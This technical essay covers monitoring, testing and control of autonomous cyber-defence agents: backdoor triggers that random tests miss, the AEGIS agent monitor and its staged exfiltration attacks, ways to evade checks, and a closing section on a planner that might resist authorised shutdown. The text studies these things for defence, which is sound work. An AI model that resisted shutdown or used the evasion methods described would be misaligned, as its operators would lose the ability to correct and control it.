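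2. Before using an algorithm for the first time, the module tests that algorithm. This is a conditional test, meaning that a particular event triggers it. The algorithm that performs the integrity check is an exception, and the module tests it at start-up.

The previous standard, FIPS 140-2, placed all the algorithm tests at start-up. A module may still run them at start-up, since that is before first use. The manual that Ubuntu distributes for OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, describes known-answer tests both at start-up and during operation. At the two highest security levels, the module must also repeat its self-tests periodically and automatically.

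If an output differs from the known answer, the test fails and the module enters an error state. Mozilla's *VE 09*, a worksheet for the previous standard, requires the documentation to show this change of state and the accompanying error signal. Under FIPS 140-3, a module in the error state may not output any data or send any commands to other modules. The mechanism can be very simple, as in Debian's *self_test.c*, part of OpenSSL's source code, which lists only four states: initialising, self-testing, running and error. FIPS 140-3 also allows an optional degraded mode, in which a module that has left the error state offers only some of its services. That option would be useful to a defence agent, which cannot protect anything while its output is blocked.

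A known-answer test can also work for a defence agent. For example, a tester could send AICAproto21 an alert about a scan and check that it chooses the decoy. A more capable planner may have several good responses to one alert, so the test would have to accept any of them. The test also has to intercept the chosen action before the agent carries it out on a real machine.

### How many faults random tests find

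A single test goes a long way for a hash function, because most faults in it would change nearly every output. A planner may go wrong only in rare situations. If a fault shows on a fraction q of inputs, n independent random tests find it with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| How often the fault shows | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
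| 1 input in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 input in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

So 1,000 tests miss a one-in-a-thousand fault 37 per cent of the time. Finding it with 95 per cent probability takes about 3,000 tests.

Random tests are unlikely to find a backdoor because its trigger almost never occurs by chance. Suppose the trigger is one particular 32-bit number in an alert. About one random alert in 4.3 billion would contain it, so a million tests have only a 0.02 per cent chance of finding the backdoor. Test results indicate the risk in service only if real inputs resemble the test inputs, but an attacker can send the trigger at any time. Tests that are not random can miss even an accidental fault. CrowdStrike's tests missed one because they all used a wildcard in the relevant field.

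An even easier method for an intruder who has read the stored tests is to alter the component so that it answers them correctly and responds to everything else as the intruder wishes. The onboard verifier chip could make this harder by keeping a large pool of tests and using each only once, as long as they looked like ordinary alerts. Known-answer tests are still useful because they take few resources to run and can detect failing hardware, damaged weights and careless tampering, which tend to affect many inputs.

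### A simple controller as backup

Since tests cannot cover every input, designers may prefer a system that stays safe even if the planner makes a mistake. The Simplex architecture does this with three parts: a complex controller that performs well but nobody has verified, a safety controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The decision module can also return control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

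The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test that works out what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more control interval and the safety controller took over after that. Let x be the current state, u the proposed command and f(x, u) the state one interval later. Let R be the set of states from which the safety controller can keep the system safe. The decision module accepts the command if

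f(x, u) ∈ R

and the system stays safe during that interval. If the system starts in R, every accepted command leaves it in R, so the safety controller can always take over in time.

Aircraft already use this idea. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) has a safety controller that performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling it up. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that run-time checks can replace the advance proof that the safety controller is safe, so designers can use a neural network even for that controller. With these checks, neural networks in one case study provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although they sometimes gave unsafe commands.

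These guarantees hold only if the decision module and the safety controller work correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An intruder in the kernel could disable all three parts if they ran on the same computer. *S3A* (2012) therefore puts the safety controller and the decision module on a separate chip and uses Simplex against malware in the complex controller. It cites Stuxnet, which reprogrammed industrial controllers, as an example of the danger.

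In an AICA, the planner would be the complex controller, and the safety controller could be the short list of fixed rules that the agent already uses when it has no time to plan. The function f is harder to supply. An aircraft's motion follows known physics, but Kott and colleagues think it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could build a sufficiently complete model of how a computer or network responds to an action. Designers could use reversibility as a rough substitute. The decision module would let the planner quarantine a file, which the safety controller could restore, but not delete one. This check is much weaker than a proof, since quarantining the wrong file for a few seconds could stop a program the drone needs to stay in the air.

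### Attesting that actions fit the job

AEGIS, the monitor that Li and colleagues built for AI agents on supercomputers, checks whether an agent's actions fit its authorised job. Each job's profile limits data access, network use, tools, running time and memory, and the flow of data between projects or agents. A user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model derive one from the job description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job number, so an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one. Once a second, a collector on the machine signs its record of the agent's activity, and a central verifier gives one of five verdicts, from compliant to critical.

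The researchers staged four attacks, which used a poisoned shared file, a temporary folder shared with another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. They ran each attack three times, starting halfway through the one-second interval, so AEGIS took about half a second to detect it. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That is very little data, but it is enough to hold a 256-bit key, which takes up 32 bytes.

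A shorter interval detects attacks sooner but uses more processor time.

| Interval between checks | Median time to detection | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.44% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.04% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.004% |

Collecting the evidence adds more overhead. In tests that repeated a single operation continuously, opening a file took 24 per cent longer, reading one 28 per cent longer, and making a network connection 4 per cent longer. Li and colleagues treat these as upper limits. In a controlled study with a more typical mix of work, the total overhead rose from 1.1 per cent with 10 agents to 4 per cent with 500. A defence agent that scans a whole disk spends much of its time opening and reading files, so its overhead could be closer to the upper limits.

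AEGIS did better than the alternatives on the same attacks. Data-leak prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four, and software that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none. But when the researchers removed any one of four specialised checks, AEGIS missed exactly one attack, and with only its rules about file locations it missed all four. Its success therefore depended on someone having foreseen each kind of attack, and the same team designed both the checks and the attacks. The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because a sample of only 42 legitimate actions is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent.

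The approach would need adapting for an AICA. A scientific job needs a limited set of files, so reading anything else is suspicious, but a defence agent may have good reason to read almost any file on the machine. Its profile would have to focus on what it changes, such as the files it deletes, the connections it cuts and the programs it stops.

### A monitor for enterprise agents

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a more general monitor for agents in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Each agent has an "operational envelope" that specifies its permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, legal constraints and degree of autonomy. While the agent works, the monitor repeats four steps:

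1. It adds the agent's latest event to the log.
2. It evaluates every safety rule against the log.
3. If the agent has violated a rule, it pauses the agent, reverses the action or alerts a person, and records the violation.
4. If the verdict on a rule is inconclusive, it increases a counter for that rule.

The counter could solve the problem with Rule 3. Tuan and Sanyal's example of a safety rule is that an agent handling a transaction of more than $10,000 must eventually file a report:

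□(amount > 10000 → ◇file_ctr).

This has the same form as Rule 3, so a monitor using the three verdicts would never find a violation, however late the report was. A limit on the counter would act as a deadline, but the published procedure does not set a limit.

The monitor also relies on a complete log that nobody can alter unnoticed. An AICA on a compromised machine would need protected hardware or a hypervisor to keep such a log. Tuan and Sanyal's experiments dealt with generating test scenarios before deployment and did not test the monitor, but they show how hard it is to write a complete set of checks.

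### When the rules are incomplete or wrong

Critics can object that a monitor checks only the rules it is given, and that people leave some out. Tuan and Sanyal gave a language model a structured description of an industry's regulations and had it write test scenarios. The scenarios covered 48.3 per cent of a checklist of 125 legal requirements, compared with 33.1 per cent for scenarios built around invented types of user. The researchers had withheld 30 per cent of the regulatory constraints as a control, so the full description might have given better coverage. In a second test they planted 25 faults in agents. The scenarios based on the regulations exposed only 40 per cent of the faults, while the best of the four methods exposed 57 per cent. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that the tests will consistently miss any regulation left out of the description. Li and colleagues report a similar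 limitation in AEGIS, which does not count an action as a violation if the profile does not cover it.

A complete rule can still fail if the software does not recognise the cases the rule covers. Tuan and Sanyal describe a bank's screening agent that was correctly required to check a United Nations sanctions list but missed two matches because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Similarly, Rule 1 protects the drone only if the monitor has an accurate list of the drone's flight-control computers.

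Rules can also be wrong. Suppose the drone has two flight-control computers and malware on one is sending dangerous commands. Isolating that computer may be the only way to save the drone, but Rule 1 forbids it. The operators could add an exception for when the other computer is healthy, but the rule would then depend on a health report that the intruder might forge.

Defenders of rules can reply that a profile should list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. An omission then usually blocks a legitimate action instead of allowing a harmful one. Li and colleagues add that an attacker cannot make a forbidden action permitted by disguising it. This is a good reply for a scientific job, which can usually wait while someone corrects the profile. It is weaker for a drone under attack, because the enemy may want a legitimate defence to be blocked. An intruder may also be able to do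 harm using only permitted actions.

Rules can be useful without covering everything the operators intend. A few rules about irreversible actions can prevent some of the worst outcomes, if the monitor is intact and its inputs are accurate. People can also read the rules, argue about them and test them on logs from past missions before the drone leaves, which is far easier than judging a model from its weights. These are good reasons to have a monitor, but a record without violations is not evidence that the agent is doing its job well.

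An agent that did nothing would obey every "never" rule, so the operators also need rules that require action, such as "respond to every confirmed intrusion within 30 seconds". On the drone with two flight-control computers, that rule could conflict with Rule 1, and the operators would have to decide before take-off which takes priority.

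## What to do when a check fails

Any check on an agent, whether it compares hashes or tests actions against rules, sometimes raises a false alarm. When a vehicle is out of contact, its operators cannot review alarms as they occur, so they have to decide before departure how strong the evidence of compromise must be to trigger each response.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 in 1,000 checks is run on a compromised agent. The check detects 95 per cent of compromises, but it also raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of sound agents. In 100,000 checks, 100 are run on compromised agents, and 95 of those raise an alarm. The other 99,900 are run on sound agents, and 999 of those raise a false alarm. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, come from compromised agents.

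A second, independent check of the same quality would confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms but only 10 of the 999 false ones. When both checks raise an alarm, they are therefore right about 90 per cent of the time. However, requiring both alarms means missing about 10 compromises in 100, whereas the first check alone misses 5.

False alarms add up over a journey. A vehicle that checks its agent every minute for six hours makes 360 checks. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the journey is 97 per cent. An agent that shut down at the first alarm would rarely finish a journey. If it shut down only when two independent checks agreed, the chance of a false shutdown would fall to about 3.5 per cent.

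The same alarm indicates a higher probability of compromise when there is already reason to suspect an intruder. If the signs of intrusion at hour two have raised that probability to 10 per cent, a single alarm raises it to 91 per cent by Bayes' rule.

### Checks that fail together

Two checks are independent only if they go wrong for unrelated reasons. Checks that read the agent's files through the same kernel or rely on the same sensor are not independent. A failing disk, for instance, can return the same damaged bytes to both. If half of each check's false alarms have a shared cause, both checks raise a false alarm about 502 times in 100,000, instead of the 10 expected if they were independent, and a double alarm means compromise only about 15 per cent of the time.

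If two checks run on the same kernel, an intruder in that kernel can deceive both at once. Running the same check twice removes only the errors that vary from run to run.

A better pair would be the onboard verifier chip's measurement of the agent and the radio computer's record of the traffic leaving the navigation computer. These use different hardware and data, so an intruder would have to deceive both. They may still share a power supply, and a drop in voltage could disturb both at once. Designers should measure how often the checks fail together on healthy machines before multiplying their error rates.

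### The threshold for action

Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised. Let S be the harm a response does if the agent is sound, and C the harm it prevents if the agent is compromised. The response is worth making when pC is greater than (1 − p)S, which means

p > S / (S + C).

The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units, since only the ratio of S to C matters.

| Response | Harm if the agent is sound | Harm prevented if it is compromised | Respond above |
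|---|---|---|---|
| Report the alarm | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Restrict the agent's actions | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Restore a clean copy | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| Hand over to another agent | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| Enter a fail-safe state | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Self-destruct | 2,000 | 150 | 93% |

Under these assumptions, a single alarm means a 9 per cent chance that the fault is real, which is enough to justify reporting the alarm and restricting the agent. A second, independent alarm raises the chance to 90 per cent, which justifies every response except self-destruction.

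Shutting down an agent that is working properly does little harm while the vehicle is parked at base, but during an attack it may result in the loss of the vehicle. Operators could therefore load a different set of thresholds for each phase of the mission. A component outside the agent has to apply these thresholds, because an intruder who controls the agent can make it ignore its own alarms.

### What each response costs

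Reporting the failure is the least demanding response, although a radio message may reveal the vehicle's position. In one scenario from Kott and colleagues, the healthy agents open a covert channel, warn one another not to trust data from the compromised vehicle, and stop sending it sensitive information. They then agree on a plan to recover it. A false report would cut off a healthy vehicle in the same way. An agent warned by another about a malicious service may stop the service at once, finish its current plan first, ask for something in return, or ignore the warning.

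Restricting the agent might mean letting it quarantine files but not delete them, or requiring a second source before it cuts a connection. The vehicle keeps most of its defence, but the intruder gains time because every drastic response has to wait for confirmation.

Restoring a clean copy removes an altered program, but it interrupts the defence and may erase what the agent has learned about the attack. It also does not fix the flaw that let the intruder in. The agent's saved goals and knowledge may contain the intruder's edits, so the restored program should not load them until they have been checked. Copying the suspect memory before the restore would help investigators but lengthen the interruption.

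The agent can hand over to another agent on the vehicle or to people elsewhere. In the centralised version of AICA, a master agent directs client agents on the other computers, and the clients can be full replicas that take over when needed. A replica has the same flaws as the master, so the intruder may be able to repeat the attack. Handing over to people requires a working link. Kott asks for a clear protocol for passing responsibility to a remote centre and back, and for coordination when the agent and the centre act at the same time. Without such a protocol, an operator who has just regained contact might reconnect a computer that the agent had isolated for good reason.

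A fail-safe state is a restricted mode for an agent that nobody can trust to act. Kott and colleagues list when and how to enter it among their research challenges. In this state, the vehicle's agent could keep existing blocks in place, continue to record events, and leave urgent responses to the simple fixed rules that serve as backup in the Simplex design. The enemy can study those rules in advance, so this state is weaker than a sound agent. Switching the agent off would not be safe, because the intruder would still be on the vehicle.

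Kott allows self-destruction only in exceptional cases, when no other option is available. It would erase the agent's keys, goals and model so that an enemy could not use them, but it would also leave the vehicle undefended. An intruder who could trigger it could disable the agent without any other attack. If agents self-destructed at a 90 per cent probability of compromise, one in ten of those destroyed would be uncompromised. Self-destruction is much easier to justify when an enemy is about to capture the vehicle, because protecting the agent's secrets may then matter more than continuing to defend the vehicle.

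### When the agent stops reporting

A captured agent may raise no alarm because the intruder has stopped it from reporting. Designers can require a signed message, often called a heartbeat, at regular intervals and treat a missing one as a warning. Each message contains a higher number than the last, so that nobody can replay an old one. The verifier chip should sign each message, and only after the latest check has passed.

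The receiver needs a threshold for how many missing messages in a row count as a failure. Suppose the chip sends one message every ten seconds for six hours and the network loses 5 per cent of them at random. Raising the alarm after two missing messages in a row would give about five false alarms per journey. Waiting for three reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 23 per cent. Waiting for four reduces it to about 1.3 per cent, but the receiver then takes about 40 seconds to detect a real failure.

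This calculation fails under jamming, because a jammer blocks every message for as long as it transmits. A receiver outside the vehicle cannot tell whether a silent agent has been jammed, captured or ordered by its crew to keep radio silence. If the enemy jams the link on 20 missions in 100 and a captured agent falls silent on one, silence means capture only about 5 per cent of the time. That may be enough to justify no longer accepting the vehicle's old credentials for sensitive requests, but not treating the vehicle as lost.

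Silence is stronger evidence inside the vehicle, because an enemy needs access to the internal network to block a message there. The radio computer could treat four missing heartbeats from the navigation computer as a failed check. An intruder can still avoid detection by leaving the heartbeats running and deceiving the check they depend on.

### Restarting without waiting for an alarm

An intruder who avoids every check may still lose control if the system restarts from clean software on a schedule. Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, built a file service that works this way and keeps the same data on several computers, called replicas. A Byzantine fault is one in which a component may behave in any way, including sending different false information to different components. Castro and Liskov argued that recovery could not depend on detection,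 because a compromised replica may appear to behave properly while the attacker takes over others.

Each replica recovers as follows:

1. A watchdog timer interrupts the replica and starts a small recovery program stored in read-only memory.
2. The program saves the replica's data and reboots the computer.
3. The replicas exchange new keys and reject messages that use the old ones, so an attacker who copied those keys cannot impersonate the recovered replica.
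4. The recovered replica compares hashes of its data with those of the others, and fetches any part that is damaged or out of date.

Recovering a replica requires a timer that an attacker cannot slow down without physical access, and a protected chip that holds the replica's private key and a counter that never goes backwards. The replicas take turns recovering so that the others can keep the service running.

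Earlier systems of this kind could guarantee correct service only if fewer than a third of the replicas failed during the system's whole lifetime. With scheduled recovery, the limit applies to a much shorter period, the window of vulnerability. This window lasts at least the time between recoveries plus twice the time between key changes. In one test, Castro and Liskov recovered each replica every 3.5 minutes and changed keys every 15 seconds, which gives a window of four minutes.

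They ran four replicas and measured how much the recoveries slowed a software-development workload.

| Stored files | Reboot time | Longest recovery | Minimum window | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 megabytes | 30 seconds | 43 seconds | 4 minutes | 16% |
| 205 megabytes | 1 second | 13 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 27% |
| 1 gigabyte | 30 seconds | 144 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 2% |

The slowdowns are small enough for a file service to use frequent recovery. They are a less reliable guide to the slowdown in a vehicle, because Castro and Liskov simulated the reboots and the protected hardware in software. An attacker can also lengthen the window by flooding the network to delay recovery. The replicas can time each recovery and alert an administrator if it takes too long, but this doesn't help when a vehicle is out of contact.

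A defence agent could restart on a schedule even without replicas. If it restarts every ten minutes and the intruder needs eight minutes to break in again, the intruder controls it for at most 20 per cent of the time. An intruder who can repeat the attack in seconds controls it almost all the time. Castro and Liskov suggest producing a differently arranged version of the software at each recovery, so that the intruder has limited time to learn how to break it.

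*Resilient Intrusion Tolerance through Proactive and Reactive Recovery* (Sousa, Bessani and colleagues) combines scheduled recovery with early recovery. Correct replicas can restart another replica as soon as they detect or suspect that it is compromised. Early recovery helps when an attacker works faster than the schedule allows for, while scheduled recovery still protects against an attacker nobody suspects.

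Data are harder to restore than programs. An agent can reload its code from read-only memory, but not its record of a current attack. Replicas of the agent can restore that record by comparing their data, provided most of the replicas are sound. Castro and Liskov warn that replication is of little use if the replicas tend to fail together, and recommend giving them different operating systems, configurations and administrators. BASE, a technique by Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov, makes this variety easier. It repairs each replica from an abstract description of the data the correct ones hold, so the replicas can store the data in different forms.

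### Other agents as judges

A group of agents can decide together whether one of them is compromised, but some of the judges may be compromised too. In the standard setting, members communicate over a network with no guaranteed delivery time. To tolerate f dishonest members, the group then needs at least

n = 3f + 1

members. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. The f dishonest members may never reply, so an agent cannot wait for more than n − f replies.
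2. The members that have not replied may be honest but slow, so up to f of the replies received may still be dishonest.
3. The honest replies, of which there may be only n − 2f, must outnumber the f dishonest ones. This requires n to be greater than 3f.

Four agents can tolerate one dishonest member, and seven can tolerate two. The supply vehicle has only three computers, so its own agents cannot tolerate any. A smaller group could be enough if messages are signed and guaranteed to arrive within a time limit, but an enemy who jams the network removes that guarantee.

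Agreement means that the honest members reach the same verdict, but they can all be wrong, for example if they rely on the same forged log. Group attestation helps because the agents exchange evidence signed by the suspect's TPM, and each judge can check the signature for itself.

The formula also assumes that each member is a separate machine. In a Sybil attack, one enemy machine pretends to be several agents. Seven honest agents can tolerate three fake ones, the limit for a group of ten, but not a fourth. Kott and colleagues propose that friendly agents share a naming scheme and receive cryptographic keys in advance. If each key stays in one vehicle's protected hardware, an enemy who captures a vehicle gains only one vote.

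They also suggest reputation scores based on each agent's observed behaviour. These may expose a careless intruder, but a patient one can behave well until its score is high, then lie when it matters most.

Judging one another also makes agents easier to find. If every agent sends its opinion to every other agent, one round takes n(n − 1) messages, or 12 for four agents and 90 for ten. Kott accepts that an agent may have to work alone when malware could observe its communications. *Collaboration and Negotiation*, a chapter in the volume Kott edited, recommends that stealthy agents communicate as little as possible and verify what they receive. The architecture also lets a command centre hide agents from one another during a severe attack, which is when they would most need a second opinion. A reasonable compromise would be to consult the group only before a response that is hard to reverse.

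### AWaRE 2.0

*Adaptivity and Antifragility*, a chapter by Uzunov, Vo and colleagues in the volume Kott edited, describes AWaRE 2.0, a design for agents that reorganise themselves after a failure. It adds a second team of agents to manage the AICAs. Contracts between these managers state what each must provide to the others, such as a certain speed of service.

The managers include a Goalkeeper, which manages the team's goals; a Replication Manager, which creates and destroys agents; and a Double for each managed program, which stands in for it. A Marketplace lists the available skills so that a manager can find a replacement for one that has failed. When a contract fails, the system tries to repair the problem at the lowest of four levels and moves up a level if that does not work.

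| Level | What changes | Possible use on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent changes its own settings or skills | The navigation agent restarts a component that has stopped |
| 2 | Two agents renegotiate their contract | The navigation and radio agents agree on fewer status messages |
| 3 | A team redistributes its work | The radio agent takes over some of the navigation agent's duties |
| 4 | Several teams reorganise together | An agent in another vehicle takes over |

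Small repairs are quick because they need little information and affect few agents. Repairs at higher levels are slower, but can use resources that a single agent would not know about. Uzunov and colleagues had a Java prototype with most of the design working, but left learning from past repairs to the next version. AWaRE would also need stealthy communications before it could manage AICAs.

The design suits failures that break a contract. Its managers currently check only whether agents meet their contracts, so an agent that meets its contract while serving an intruder does not trigger a repair. Renegotiation could also help the intruder, for example if a compromised agent asked for less frequent checks and its partner agreed. Designers should therefore not let agents renegotiate security checks. They should also protect the Changemaster, the single manager in each team that carries out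 repairs at levels 3 and 4, because whoever controls it can reassign everyone else's duties.

### Corrections that look like attacks

Kott and colleagues require an AICA to defend and preserve itself, but also to let a controller observe, direct and modify its actions, and even update its software. An operator who stops the agent, replaces its program or edits its goals makes the same changes to the computer as an intruder would. The agent cannot tell the operator from an intruder by the change alone, so it has to check who authorised the change.

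An order could pass through five checks before it takes effect:

1. The signature matches a public key that the operators loaded before departure and that software on the vehicle cannot replace.
2. The order names this vehicle, so that an enemy cannot redirect an order meant for another.
3. Its serial number is higher than that of the last accepted order, so that an enemy cannot replay an old shutdown command.
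4. The signer has authority for this kind of change. A technician might be able to install an approved release but not alter the rules of engagement.
5. The change stays within the outer limits that the designers set.

The verifier chip should make these checks and carry out a valid shutdown itself, because an agent that an intruder controls would refuse to stop and a sound agent might refuse by mistake. In the architecture's example, the agent asks a command centre whether to delete a suspicious application and receives an authenticated order. It checks whether it can carry out the order, replies "will do" or "cannot do" with a reason, and later reports the result. If the command centre doesn't answer, the agent decides for itself. This discretion works well for deleting an application, because the agent may know that an essential service depends on it. For a shutdown, the agent should be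 able to object to the order but not block it.

A signature is stronger evidence that a change was authorised than the time or place of the change. In the architecture's example of an infected vehicle, the malware arrived during authorised maintenance. A maintenance period can make a change more plausible, but the change should still require a signature.

Mistaking a correction for an attack can be worse than an ordinary false alarm. Suppose a faulty rule makes the agent isolate healthy computers, and the operators send a new rule to replace it. If the agent classes the new rule as malware, it blocks it and may warn other agents that the command centre is compromised. Those agents would then reject the centre's orders too, and the operators would lose control of the whole group.

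A planner can resist an authorised shutdown even if its code has no faults. If its goal is to keep the vehicle's computers working until arrival, it may predict that its own shutdown would make this less likely and plan to prevent it. The rules for self-defence therefore have to exempt validly authorised orders, and the planner must not be able to change that exemption. Kott and colleagues leave open how and why to overrule an agent's goals in specified circumstances. A separate chip that can stop the agent partly answers how, because it does not depend on the agent's goals.

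If the agent accepts a forged command, an attacker gains the operators' powers. A forged shutdown leaves the vehicle undefended, and a forged change of goals turns the agent against it. Temporary restrictions could require one signature, because the operators can reverse them, but granting the agent wider powers or permanently deleting it could require two.

Orders signed with stolen keys pass every identity test, because a thief's signature is as valid as an operator's. Requiring two of three operators to sign helps only if they keep their keys in different places. Otherwise, one burglary could take all three. Limits that no operator's key can change would still block the worst orders, such as stopping the navigation program while the vehicle is moving.

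A thief who could also replace the operators' public keys would lock the operators out. Replacing those keys should require a separate recovery key, which the operators keep offline at base and never use for ordinary orders. Once they discover the theft, they can use the recovery key to cancel the stolen keys. A vehicle out of contact will not receive the cancellation and will obey the thief until the stolen keys expire or the link returns.
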